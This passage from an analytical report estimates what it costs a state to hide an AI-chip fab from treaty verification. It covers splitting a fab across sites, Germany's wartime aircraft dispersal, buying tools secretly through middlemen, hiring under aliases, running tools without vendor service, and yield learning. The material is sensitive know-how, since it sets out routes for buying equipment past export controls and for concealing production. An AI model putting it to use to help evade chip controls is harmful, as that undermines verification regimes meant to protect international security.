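| Two sites of 5,000 | 6 | 26 | 2 | $470 million | $620 million |
| Sites of 6,000 and 4,000 | 5 | 25 | 2 | $415 million | $565 million |
| Four sites of 2,500 | 8 | 28 | 4 | $620 million | $920 million |
| One site of 4,000 and three of 2,000 | 5 | 25 | 4 | $455 million | $755 million |

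Without spares, two equal sites cost 13% more than one, and four equal sites cost 49% more. Most of the extra money goes on scanners, which at four sites would sit idle more than a third of the time. Unequal sites of 6,000 and 4,000, however, fit the scanners exactly and cost no more than a single site. It's easy to find sizes that suit every tool when there are only three types, but a real fab has dozens, and no split would suit them all.

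Spares are harder to avoid. If a site's only scanner breaks, the site stops. A single fab can keep one spare for all 10,000 wafers, but four sites need one each because moving and recalibrating a scanner takes weeks. With spares, two sites cost 15 to 27% more than one, and four sites cost 54 to 88% more, depending on how the planner splits the fab.

Splitting production across several sites also multiplies staff. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees. If a fab needs a specialist on duty for each of 30 types of tool, every site needs about 150 specialists, however few wafers it makes.

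Published estimates of wafer cost against fab size come mostly from one modeller, Scotten Jones. The Memory Guy reports that, in his model, a fab making 250,000 wafers a month has a cost per wafer 1% higher than one making a million. At 70,000 wafers the cost is 5% higher, and at 8,000 it is 50% higher. A simple formula comes close to all three figures. If Q is the number of wafers a month, then

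cost per wafer ≈ cost in a very large fab × (1 + 4,000 ÷ Q)

It's as if every site had to pay for an extra 4,000 wafers a month, whatever it produced. Each wafer costs 40% more than at a very large fab if the site makes 10,000 a month, 80% more at 5,000 and 160% more at 2,500. Replacing the 10,000-wafer reference fab with two half-size plants would therefore raise the cost of a wafer by about 29%, and using four quarter-size plants would raise it by 86%. The two smaller sizes are below the range that Jones's figures cover, and the figures are for flash memory, which uses a different mix of tools from processors. The results are close to the upper figures in the spares example, but partly by luck, because most of the numbers in that example are invented.

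The formula also estimates the cost of the floor space a cover business takes up. If the cover business left room for only 6,700 wafers a month, each wafer would cost about 14% more than at the reference fab. With room for only 5,000, each would cost 29% more.

Estimates for TSMC's Arizona fabs suggest a smaller penalty, though for larger plants. *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited* (Jones, 2021) cites an earlier calculation that running a fab there cost 3.4% more than in Taiwan because of differences between the countries, and another 3.8% more because the fab was smaller. Another estimate on SemiWiki, the industry site that published the article, puts Arizona wafers 7% above Taiwan's if the two complexes were the same size, and 17% above at the smaller size TSMC chose. The formula predicts that a wafer would cost about 15% more at 20,000 a month than at 100,000. The estimated effect of size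 therefore ranges from 4 to 15% for a plant twice as big as the reference fab.

TechInsights, which owns the cost model that Jones developed, says that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. The comparison, described in TechInsights' *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*, is between two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity and equipment, so it excludes the effect of size. If the estimates are roughly right, the size of each site matters more than its location, at least below 10,000 wafers a month.

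Fabs of the size that dispersal requires were once normal. *Economics of microfabrication*, a set of lecture slides by Franssila, puts a typical fab's output at 1,000 wafers a month in 1970, 10,000 in 1990 and 100,000 in 2020. The business scholar Clayton Christensen wrote, in an article in Isegoria's *The New Economics of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, that a modern fab has to make at least 5,000 to 10,000 wafers of a product each month to justify its scale. A government that wants chips at any price can ignore this threshold, but it still has to obtain the extra tools. Under export controls, that may be harder than finding the money.

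The penalty for splitting a fab can also be expressed on the cost index. Engineers often assume that a building's cost rises with its size to the power of 0.6, which makes two half-size buildings 32% more expensive than one full-size building and four quarter-size buildings 74% more expensive. Adding the tool costs from the example with spares gives an index of about 120 to 128 for two sites and 159 to 184 for four. Splitting the reference fab in two would cost about as much as putting it underground at an m of 2, and splitting it in four would cost considerably more. Dispersal probably saves no construction time, since large fabs take about as long to build as small ones in VerWey's data. Each site also makes fewer wafers to learn from, so yield improves more slowly.

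### Moving unfinished wafers between sites

In the tool example, every site makes complete chips. The state could instead split the steps among the sites and buy only one set of each expensive tool, but it would then have to move unfinished wafers between sites.

The effect on output depends on where the state divides the process between sites. Suppose one site did all the lithography and another did everything else. A 7 nm wafer made without EUV might need about 60 rounds of lithography, and so 120 trips between the sites. If each trip took half a day, including packing, unpacking and checking, the trips would add 60 days to a production time of roughly three months. The fab would have about 20,000 extra wafers in transit at any moment. It would eventually reach the same monthly output, but two months later.

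Damage in transit would permanently reduce output. If each journey ruined one wafer in a thousand, 120 journeys would ruin about 11% of the wafers. Even a smooth trip could ruin wafers if it took too long, because some freshly etched surfaces react with air and moisture within hours. Fabs therefore limit how long a wafer may wait between certain steps. Sealed boxes of dry nitrogen help, but a delayed van could still spoil a whole batch.

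The two sites would also have trouble matching their tools. Each layer has to line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, and every scanner distorts its pattern slightly differently, so fabs often send a wafer back to the same scanner for its most critical layers. If the sites split those layers between them, they would have to keep measuring their scanners against each other, and errors would show up as dead chips days or weeks later.

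SMIC reportedly avoids these problems by connecting two of its fabs with a bridge. According to Patel and colleagues, an automated overhead track carries wafers between them, so they form one continuous cleanroom and "effectively one fab". One building is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to it. The other is free to import many tools because it officially makes only older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues infer from this layout that the two buildings share tools for advanced chips, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside.

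For a hidden fab, the bridge mainly shows how much of the penalty for splitting comes from distance. Two buildings joined by a track can share spares, inspection tools and engineers, and the wafers never go outdoors. On Jones's figures, two 5,000-wafer buildings working as one fab would avoid nearly all of the 29% penalty. But SMIC's buildings are next to each other in plain view, because the arrangement is meant to get around an export rule. Patel and colleagues also describe a gallium nitride start-up building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that they link to Huawei. Separate sites that close could share engineers and spare parts, but a bridge from a declared fab would show inspectors where the secret one is.

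If the sites are far apart, it makes sense to divide the process only once. American researchers have studied such a division, for reasons that had little to do with hiding a factory. The US government ran its own chip fab at Fort Meade, Maryland, until 2006, according to Insights From Leading Edge (2013), a trade column. It then relied on approved "trusted foundries", but these couldn't provide everything it needed, and the most advanced foundries were abroad or foreign-owned.

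In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the Trusted Integrated Chips programme. IARPA says the programme aimed to protect designs by developing *split manufacturing*, in which one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the wiring above them, so the first never sees the complete circuit. According to a notice republished by SAM Daily (2011), IARPA would pay for both halves through shared production runs, in which several designs share a wafer. The notice invited proposals for processors, memory, radio and optical chips.

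Published results on chip performance and size are encouraging. Researchers split production of 130 nm test chips between foundries after the first layer of wiring. They found "negligible performance and area overhead" compared with making the whole chip at one foundry, according to an abstract on SemiWiki. Later work reached 28 nm, but people in the industry still have doubts about yield and cost.

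This helps a hidden fab less than it seems to. The researchers measured the speed and size of the chips, but not how many wafers a factory would lose if it did this thousands of times a month. Test runs are also small enough for engineers to look after every wafer. At 7 nm the lowest layers of wiring are nearly as fine as the transistors, so a state would have to divide the process above those layers for the second site to use older tools. One division adds only one journey, a few days and very little breakage. It reduces the number of tools at each site, but the two sites together still need all of them.

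### What dispersal cost the German aircraft industry

In February 1944 Germany issued a general order to scatter its aircraft industry to protect it from Allied bombing. The main American study of the results is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which draws on captured records, factory visits and interviews with German managers. Otto Saur, the official in charge, planned to move 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 were in use by the end of the war. In the 1946 article *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, Gilbert, who helped prepare the report, counts 329 locations in March and April 1944 alone.

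The Survey estimated that bombing reduced German aircraft production by about 18,500 between July 1943 and December 1944, and that dispersal caused about half of the loss and factory damage the rest. Germany reportedly built 53,000 aircraft in that period, so dispersal reduced production by roughly 13% of what it would otherwise have been. This figure is uncertain because the investigators measured the loss against official production plans, which may have been too ambitious. Most of the dispersal happened in the last ten of the 18 months, so the percentage lost during those months was probably higher.

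Dr Frydag, the head of the German industry's main aircraft committee, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, including those who moved materials, inspected parts and chased late deliveries. He also said that indirect workers, who support production without doing it, rose from a little over 40% of the workforce to somewhat over 50%. The two estimates are consistent. If 60 direct workers had 40 people supporting them and later needed 60, the indirect share would rise from 40% to 50% and the workforce would grow by 20%.

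The payroll suggests a bigger increase. The Survey lists 356,361 workers in the main and dispersed aircraft plants in October 1944, and 202,025 of them (57%) were indirect. Compared with Frydag's 40%, that implies at least a third more workers for the same number of people on the line. Dispersal was only part of the cause, since Germany was also replacing skilled men with forced labourers, prisoners and new recruits.

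Splitting a plant into several buildings made it less efficient even when they shared a site. Before the war the Air Ministry had limited most new factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so that a single bomb couldn't wreck a whole plant. Frydag estimated that these plants were 20 to 25% less efficient than one large building would have been. In a fab, a wafer bridge between buildings would recover some of that loss, but it wouldn't help with supervision or stores.

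The engine makers had mixed results. BMW began moving its Munich engine plant to a railway tunnel in Alsace in June 1944, finished in September, and then had to move it back as the Allies advanced. It lost several thousand engines as a result, more than it had lost to earlier bombing. Monthly output of its main engine at Munich fell from 1,000 in May to 445 in July, but a heavy raid in May makes it impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the move. Junkers said that it spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal and lost three months of output by moving engine production into the tunnels at Nordhausen. At Daimler-Benz's main engine plant, output recovered to only 70% of its earlier rate after the machine shop moved underground. But Henschel's engine works at Kassel was producing as much as ever by December 1944, and a plant at Taucha passed its old peak within five months of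 being bombed.

Working conditions underground explain some of the difference. Daimler-Benz moved part of its engine production to a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where it planned to install 2,500 machine tools. Damp air damaged the machines, falling rock killed workers and power cuts were frequent. Its managers concluded that working underground was "a hopeless undertaking" unless the plant had its own power, water, forge and foundry. Another firm put engine production in a salt mine, where humidity corroded its precision tools, and had to take some machines apart to get them down the shaft. Junkers, in a different salt mine, had no complaints about the air. The tunnels at Nordhausen also worked reasonably well, and Gilbert notes that Germany had built them for the purpose, with four level entrances. This supports the earlier doubts about using old mines for a fab.

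Messerschmitt hid production more cheaply by building wooden sheds in forests near the motorways, painting the roofs green and assembling parts of jet fighters inside. The Survey reproduces the company's comparison of these sheds with an underground plant, which is the only direct comparison of its kind here.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor space | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft planned, 27,000 finished |
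| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | none |

Based on planned floor space, a productive square foot cost almost eight times as much underground. The ratio for a fab would be far smaller, because a fab can't run in a wooden shed and both versions would need the same cleanroom. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory. Dispersal in general concealed production well, with Allied estimates of German aircraft production in 1944 almost 50% too low.

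Despite this success, German managers wanted to bring production back together because there weren't enough experienced supervisors or inspectors for hundreds of small plants. Factories had sent master tools round to check that their parts stayed interchangeable, but this system broke down as transport failed. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained after the war that landing gear wheels did not always match. By 1945 Germany was building concrete bunkers of about a million square feet each to put production under one roof again. Japan hastily began dispersing aircraft engine plants before the tunnels, buildings and power connections were ready, and output fell, according to a separate US Strategic Bombing Survey summary.

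Some of this would be easier for a treaty violator, because its railways would not be bombed and it could design the small sites before building them, whereas Germany moved working factories in a hurry. The labour figures also matter less to a modern fab, where machines do most of the work. If labour makes up a tenth of the cost of a wafer, 20 to 40% more workers would raise that cost by only 2 to 4%.

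A fab would do worse in other ways. An aircraft factory can make a wing in one town and a fuselage in another, and dust harms neither part, but a wafer is one object that has to go through all its steps in order. Germany also had far more factory space than it needed. The Survey estimated the excess at 100% or more before the main bombing campaign, and most plants worked a single shift until 1944. When dispersal reduced their output, they could make up much of the loss by adding a second shift. Fabs already run day and night, so a dispersed fab could replace its lost output only by buying more tools.

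## How secret purchasing and staffing delay a fab

Wherever a state hides its fab, it has to get machines and people to the site without toolmakers or foreign governments learning where they went. Tools account for 75 of the 100 points on the reference fab's cost index, so paying a third more for them would add 25 points, as much as building underground at an m of 2. There seem to be no published prices for tools bought secretly. The best evidence comes from Chinese chipmakers, which have worked under export controls for years but do not hide their main fabs.

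### What sanctions have already taken away

Sanctions and secrecy deprive a fab of some of the same things, but the concealment penalty should include only the losses from secrecy. SMIC's fabs are in known locations. American toolmakers are barred from servicing its advanced lines, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, still can. A hidden fab would also lose service from those two companies.

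| | Open fab, no export controls | Open advanced fab in China, 2026 | Hidden fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | any maker | Chinese makers, and foreign tools outside the controls | middlemen, second-hand dealers, domestic makers or the state's own open fabs |
| Makers' engineers | all | Dutch and Japanese | none |
| Spare parts | all makers | many, some from unofficial vendors | stockpiles and unofficial vendors |
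| Recruitment | public | public | private approaches, then vetting |

A country with free access to foreign tools would lose more by hiding a fab than China would, because China has already lost some of that access.

The US Congress may soon tighten export controls further. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls. The Next Web reported that it would also ban the servicing of machines already installed in China. The Chinese trade site ICSmart, cited by TrendForce, judged that losing maintenance would hurt more than losing new tools alone. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

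The final terms are unclear. Tom's Hardware describes the servicing limits as part of the "original bill", which suggests they may have changed. The deadline for allies was 150 days in the spring, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives eight months. If the servicing ban survives, hiding a Chinese fab would be less of a disadvantage, but only because open fabs would be worse off.

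### Buying tools without saying who they are for

Five companies make 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five in 2024. The committee found that some buyers got around restrictions by using new companies. For instance, the American toolmaker Lam Research may have shifted sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese firms to substitutes that the US government had not yet restricted.

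Those substitute buyers presumably paid ordinary prices, since they bought directly from the maker. But Lam knew who its customers were and could send engineers to install the tools. A hidden fab would have to move each machine again after delivery or buy it from somebody else. The committee also recommended that toolmakers sell only to the final user and that exporters track where their machines are, which would make both routes harder.

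Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret Chinese project to build an EUV machine salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and older ASML machines were on sale at Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025. But a fab needs hundreds of complete tools that work together, not just parts for a prototype.

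Middlemen would charge for the risk, and some machines would arrive damaged or incomplete. If this added 10 to 40% to the price of the tools, the fab's index would rise by 7.5 to 30 points. These percentages are guesses. A 20% premium, or 15 points, would cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion for the reference fab.

Delay is probably a bigger problem, because a fab can't finish a chip until it has at least one working tool of every type. Suppose it needs 30 types, and each has a 90% chance of arriving on schedule. The chance that all 30 arrive on time is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If a failed purchase adds a six-month delay and the next attempt has the same odds, the fab will most likely be six months late, with about a one in four chance of a year or more. If each type had a 99% chance, which is closer to what an ordinary customer might expect, the fab would start on time about three times in four.

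This treats each purchase as independent. In practice, one exposed middleman could cost the state many tools at once.

A state with a large chip industry could avoid much of this by taking tools from its own open fabs. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, counts 343 DUV machines that China uses for advanced chips. The reference fab would need five, or about 1.5% of that total, at the 2,000 wafer starts per scanner assumed in the dispersal example. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, estimated that China imported about 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, so five is less than three weeks of imports. The state would pay no middleman, but its open fabs would lose the output of the five machines, and treaty inspectors might well be counting them.

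China could also make tools at home, so that no foreign supplier would know about them. This looks feasible for etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese machines for these steps are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers an hour. Lithography is much harder. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that China planned to build only about five immersion DUV machines of its own in 2026, and Chiu describes them as not yet ready for production.

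### Running tools without their makers

ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. An expert cited in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. CNAS expects that losing this maintenance would significantly degrade China's DUV machines within a year, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working altogether in that time.

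If the CNAS estimate were right, a hidden fab with a 12-month ramp-up would fail at about the time it reached full output. But the claim is probably too strong. CNAS made it while arguing for a servicing ban, and SMIC reached volume production at 7 nm in 2023 even though US controls had barred American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. That ban has gaps, though, because the US government has licensed some sales to SMIC and the ban doesn't cover ASML's scanners, which are the hardest tools to maintain.

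ChinaTalk gives a good reason to expect a slower decline. Most of the engineers who service foreign tools in China are Chinese and would stay if their employers left, so the fabs could hire them at higher salaries. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects a Chinese company to do this and to take the machines apart for their data.

Parts are harder to replace than people. The laser that produces a DUV scanner's light wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common. According to ChinaTalk, nobody really knows how this would turn out. A hidden fab would have the same difficulty and would also have to conceal its orders. It could buy years of spares in advance, but their cost would come on top of the price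 premium, and some supplies, such as the light-sensitive coating, expire within months.

ASML says that its local engineers resolve about 95% of problems and pass the rest to regional specialists. Suppose a hidden fab hired equally good engineers but had nobody else to call. If each of its five scanners broke down twice a month, the fab would have 120 breakdowns a year, six of which would need a specialist. If each of those six took four extra weeks to fix, the fab would lose 24 of its 260 scanner-weeks a year, or about 9%. The loss would be about 5% if each took two extra weeks and about 18% if each took eight.

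The cost of lower uptime, the share of time a tool is available to work, follows from a simple formula. If an open fab's tools are available 90% of the time and a hidden fab's are available *u*% of the time, then

extra tool cost to keep the same output = 75 × (90 ÷ u − 1)

| Uptime in the hidden fab | Output with the same tools, against the open fab | Extra index points to restore output |
|---|---|---|
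| 85% | 94% | 4 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 75% | 83% | 15 |
| 60% | 67% | 38 |

An uptime of 80% is a reasonable central assumption because it matches the scanner example. The extra tools would also need maintenance, so the real cost would be slightly higher.

An incident at SMIC in 2025 gives some idea of how badly maintenance can go wrong in an open fab. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that a problem during annual maintenance had affected the precision of its processes and its yield (SMM, 2025). Engineers also found that some newly installed equipment needed improvement. First-quarter revenue rose 1.8%, compared with a forecast of 6 to 8%. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Top Chipmaker SMIC Warns Production Issues Hit Sales* (2025) reported that SMIC then expected second-quarter sales to fall by 4 to 6%, compared with a projected rise of about 8%. That would leave sales 11 to 13% below the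 projection.

Electronics Weekly (2025) blamed the export controls, which it said forced SMIC to use its own engineers for work that suppliers' engineers usually do. It added that suppliers had skipped tests to ship tools before new restrictions took effect. SMIC mentioned neither problem in its own explanation. Its shipments still rose 15% in the first quarter, so the fabs kept running. According to GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025), Zhao called the incident a one-off and expected its effects to last four to five months.

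Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, fared much worse. After the US government banned exports to it in October 2018, KLA and Lam recalled their engineers, ASML left within days, and equipment deliveries stopped, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). UMC, the Taiwanese company developing Jinhua's process, had sent about 300 engineers, and more than 200 went home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would halt by March 2019 as imported materials ran out.

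Jinhua lost its suppliers, its process partner and its materials almost at once, so we can't tell from its case how much the toolmakers' engineers mattered. But Jinhua was still installing equipment, whereas SMIC had years of experience with its tools. Like Jinhua, a new hidden fab would start without that experience, unless the state could staff it with people from somewhere like SMIC.

I haven't found a measured installation time for a fab without the makers' help. If installing the tools took 15 months instead of the ten in the reference schedule, the five-month delay would be roughly as long as SMIC expected its problems to last, and the reference fab would lose about 2.5 million working dies. Unlike a late purchase, this delay can't overlap with construction, because the building has to be ready first.

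### Hiring people who can't say where they work

The secret EUV project in Shenzhen is the best recent example of how a government staffs a hidden chip programme, though it is a laboratory, not a fab. Most of what Reuters reported about it came from people who spoke anonymously. They said that former ASML engineers had built a prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Many of the engineers were born in China and had recently retired, so they had fewer professional ties to hold them back.

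China began recruiting chip experts from abroad aggressively in 2019. Signing bonuses started at $420,000 to $700,000, according to policy documents that Reuters reviewed, and recruits also got help buying a home. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was allowed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there.

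Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the wider network of firms and institutes, has similar rules. Its chip staff often sleep at work and can't go home during the week, and teams with sensitive tasks have limited access to phones. The company keeps the teams apart, so that "they don't know what the other teams work on". In a separate group, about 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while a camera films each desk.

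The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 and its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019, but ASML had no existing machine to copy.

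CNAS warns that Beijing has often overstated its progress with chipmaking equipment. This is less of a concern for a project the government was trying to hide, but the sources could still have exaggerated. They blamed the remaining gap mainly on optics, because researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. This difficulty is an effect of export controls. None of the sources reportedly said that the aliases or the isolation had slowed the work, and there is no open Chinese EUV project to compare it with. The secrecy failed within a year of the prototype's completion.

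A fab that needed 150 specialists, the number used in the dispersal example, would pay roughly $63 million to $105 million in bonuses, or one to four points on the reference fab's index. Housing, guards and vetting would add to this, but the total would probably not come close to the premium on tools.

Hiring could still cause a delay. An open fab can advertise and choose from everyone who applies, while a hidden one has to find suitable people, check them and approach them privately. At ten recruits a month, the hidden fab would have its 150 specialists after 15 months, about when the first tools would arrive in the reference schedule. At five a month, it would need 30 months, six months longer than the open fab takes to process its first wafers.

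Hiring and purchasing can continue while crews dig or convert a building. Excavation gives an underground fab ten extra months for both, so most of these delays would overlap with the digging. The fab would then start about 15 months late, ten for digging and five for installation. A fab in a good cover building doesn't have those extra months. It would start five to 11 months late, depending on whether the state already had the tools, minus the four months that a suitable building saves.

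### Whether secrecy slows the work itself

Much of what people know about running a complicated process is never written down, and secrecy makes this *tacit knowledge* harder to share. The most detailed research on this problem in secret programmes concerns biological weapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that information and expertise alone did not guarantee a successful programme. Management, organisation and social environment also mattered, and they affected covert programmes more because secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads.

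Her later book of the same name made the argument at length. In a review, Lynn Eden of Stanford summarised its account of the Soviet programme, in which secrecy, central planning, shortages and political interference led people to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures and even to fake results (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Eden also explained that written instructions are a poor substitute for people, because laboratories usually learn a method from a researcher who can demonstrate it, and users often change methods without recording the changes.

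If engineers at a secret fab adjusted an etching recipe and were not allowed to tell the lithography team, the next layer might not line up. A manager who feared punishment might also report a better yield than the fab was getting, and there would be no customers or outside auditors to notice.

The Soviet bioweapons programme is poor evidence that secrecy stops a programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes nearly 50 institutes and plants that the Soviet Union secretly ran under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. The country reportedly made hundreds of tons of anthrax after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The American programme had no such treaty to evade, yet Eden called it "anemic" because of its poor coordination and low priority. Bad management seems to have done at least as much harm as secrecy.

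It's also hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the other causes, because nobody ran an identical Soviet programme in the open. An Arms Control Association review of the book lists the need for secrecy alongside political interference, funding and changes of mission or staff. Bioweapons may also be a misleading comparison, since they pose difficulties that nuclear weapons do not, as Ouagrham-Gormley discusses in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

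The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was both secret and fast. The army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built the first full-scale plutonium reactor in about a year.

But Groves did not have to hide from satellites or treaty inspectors, and the war economy concealed his purchases. The country's best industrial companies also worked for him and could put their own engineers on site, which a hidden fab's suppliers could not do. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, partly because it developed several ways of making bomb material at once in case some failed. That heavy spending made it fast, but Soviet spies still learned its secrets.

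There is some evidence that compartmentalisation slowed part of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that young army technicians at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months. That is nine times the speed, but the technicians had also found better ways to run the machines, and Feynman may have embellished the story in the thirty years since.

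Los Alamos also held regular meetings where its scientists discussed problems across divisions, despite Groves's worries about security. A hidden fab could also let everyone on site talk freely while restricting outside contact. This would avoid much of the Soviet problem, but the fab's engineers still could not call the people who built their tools.

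## How concealment slows the improvement of yield

A hidden fab can have its building, tools and staff in place and still turn out few working chips. Secrecy slows the search for defects during the ramp-up, and each remaining defect wastes more silicon because AI dies are large.

### From defect density to yield

The simplest yield formula treats flaws as landing on the wafer at random. If A is the area of a die in square centimetres and D is the defect density, then

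Y = exp(−A × D)

In the Poisson model, A × D is the average number of fatal flaws per die, and Y is the chance that a die has none. At a defect density of 0.1, the reference die of 6 square centimetres averages 0.6 flaws, so about 55% of the dies work. At a density of 0.2, only 30% do.

Real fabs tend to get higher yields than the formula predicts because flaws cluster. A scratch or a badly adjusted machine can ruin one side of a wafer without damaging the rest, and a second flaw on a dead die does no further harm. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) cites earlier work in which the variance in the number of defects could be ten times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal.

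Suppose half of the reference dies sit in areas with no flaws and the other half in areas with a flaw density of 0.4. The average density is 0.2, which would mean a 30% yield if the flaws were spread evenly. But all of the dies in the flawless areas work, along with 9% of the others, so the yield is about 55%.

The negative binomial formula allows for clustering:

Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. The table assumes an α of 2. The last column gives the reference fab's monthly output of working dies under the Poisson formula.

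| Defect density (per sq cm) | Yield of 6 sq cm die, Poisson | Yield of 6 sq cm die, clustered | Yield of 1 sq cm die, Poisson | Working 6 sq cm dies a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 59% | 90% | 494,000 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 39% | 82% | 271,000 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 28% | 74% | 149,000 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 16% | 61% | 45,000 |

The worked examples use the Poisson formula because it has only one unknown, but this probably makes them overstate the loss at high defect densities.

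### Why large dies suffer most

When the defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a fab making dies of 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, loses about a third of its output, while the reference fab loses 91%. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be nearly useless for AI chips.

Chipmakers have two main ways to reduce this loss. One is to use dies that only partly work. An AI processor consists mostly of many copies of the same small block, so the maker can switch off a faulty block and keep the rest. The full design of Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on. Suppose repeated blocks cover 70% of the reference die and the design can tolerate up to two flaws in them. The share of usable dies would then be 83% at a defect density of 0.1, 66% at 0.2, 50% at 0.3 and 26% at 0.5. Poor defect control still causes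 a large loss, but proportionally a much smaller one than the fall from 55% to 5%. A state making chips for its own use could accept dies with even more faults, since it has no customers to satisfy.

The other way is to make smaller dies and join them in one package. If four dies of 1.5 square centimetres replaced each reference die, about 64% of them would work at a defect density of 0.3, compared with 17% of the large ones. The connections between the dies take up extra silicon, and if they added 10% to the area, the yield would fall to about 61%. The packaging plant also has to join the dies reliably, because one bad joint can waste four good dies.

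Both methods need a chip designed for them, and both help an open fab too. They reduce the penalty for a hidden fab by making a high defect density matter less, but they don't help the fab find its defects any faster.

### How engineers raise the yield

Engineers improve yield mostly by testing finished wafers, mapping the dead dies, working out which step caused the pattern and proposing a change. Then they have to show that the change helps. Bohn describes the usual test, in which a fab splits a batch of 25 or 50 wafers just before the step in question, processes half the old way and half the new way, and recombines the halves for the remaining steps. Engineers then compare the average yields of the two halves.

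The result of an experiment in a fab takes weeks or months to arrive because the wafers still have to go through the rest of the process, and it may be wrong. When Bohn studied fabs, each had about 1,000 settings that engineers could control and a similar number of environmental conditions, so yields varied a lot from wafer to wafer even when nobody had changed anything. He simulated the same experiment using wafer-by-wafer data from five plants. In four of them, the chance of missing a 3% improvement in yield was above 20%. The noise in yield differed between plants by a factor of four to ten, depending on the measure. He probably understated the problem, since he left out one unusually noisy period and an engineer at one plant had picked batches that had gone well.

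Most improvements after a process's first year are small, between 0.5 and 3 percentage points. The number of wafers needed to detect one is roughly

wafers in each half of the test = 2 × (2.5 × s ÷ d)²

Here *s* is the typical wafer-to-wafer variation in yield and *d* is the improvement, both in percentage points. The 2.5 corresponds to a one in 20 chance of adopting a useless change and a one in five chance of missing a real one. If *s* is 10, which is a guess, detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 280 wafers in total and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 2,500. Those 2,500 wafers are a quarter of a month's production at the reference fab and a full month's production at a fab a quarter of its size.

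This is the main reason fewer wafers mean slower learning. It isn't a strict limit, because the test wafers still produce chips and a careful engineer can try several changes on the same wafers. Fabs also shorten the wait by running wafers through only part of the process and inspecting them between steps.

Longer production times have a similar effect. Suppose the defect density starts at 0.3, each round of fixes cuts it by 30%, and engineers need half a month to analyse each set of results. A wafer takes about three months to make at 7 nm, so the reference fab can complete three rounds one after another during its 12-month ramp-up and reach a density of about 0.1, for a yield of 54%. If the state split the process between two distant sites and transport added two months, the fab would complete only two rounds and reach a density of 0.15, for a yield of 41%. Engineers work on many problems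 at once, so this example applies mainly to defects that stay hidden until engineers fix another one.

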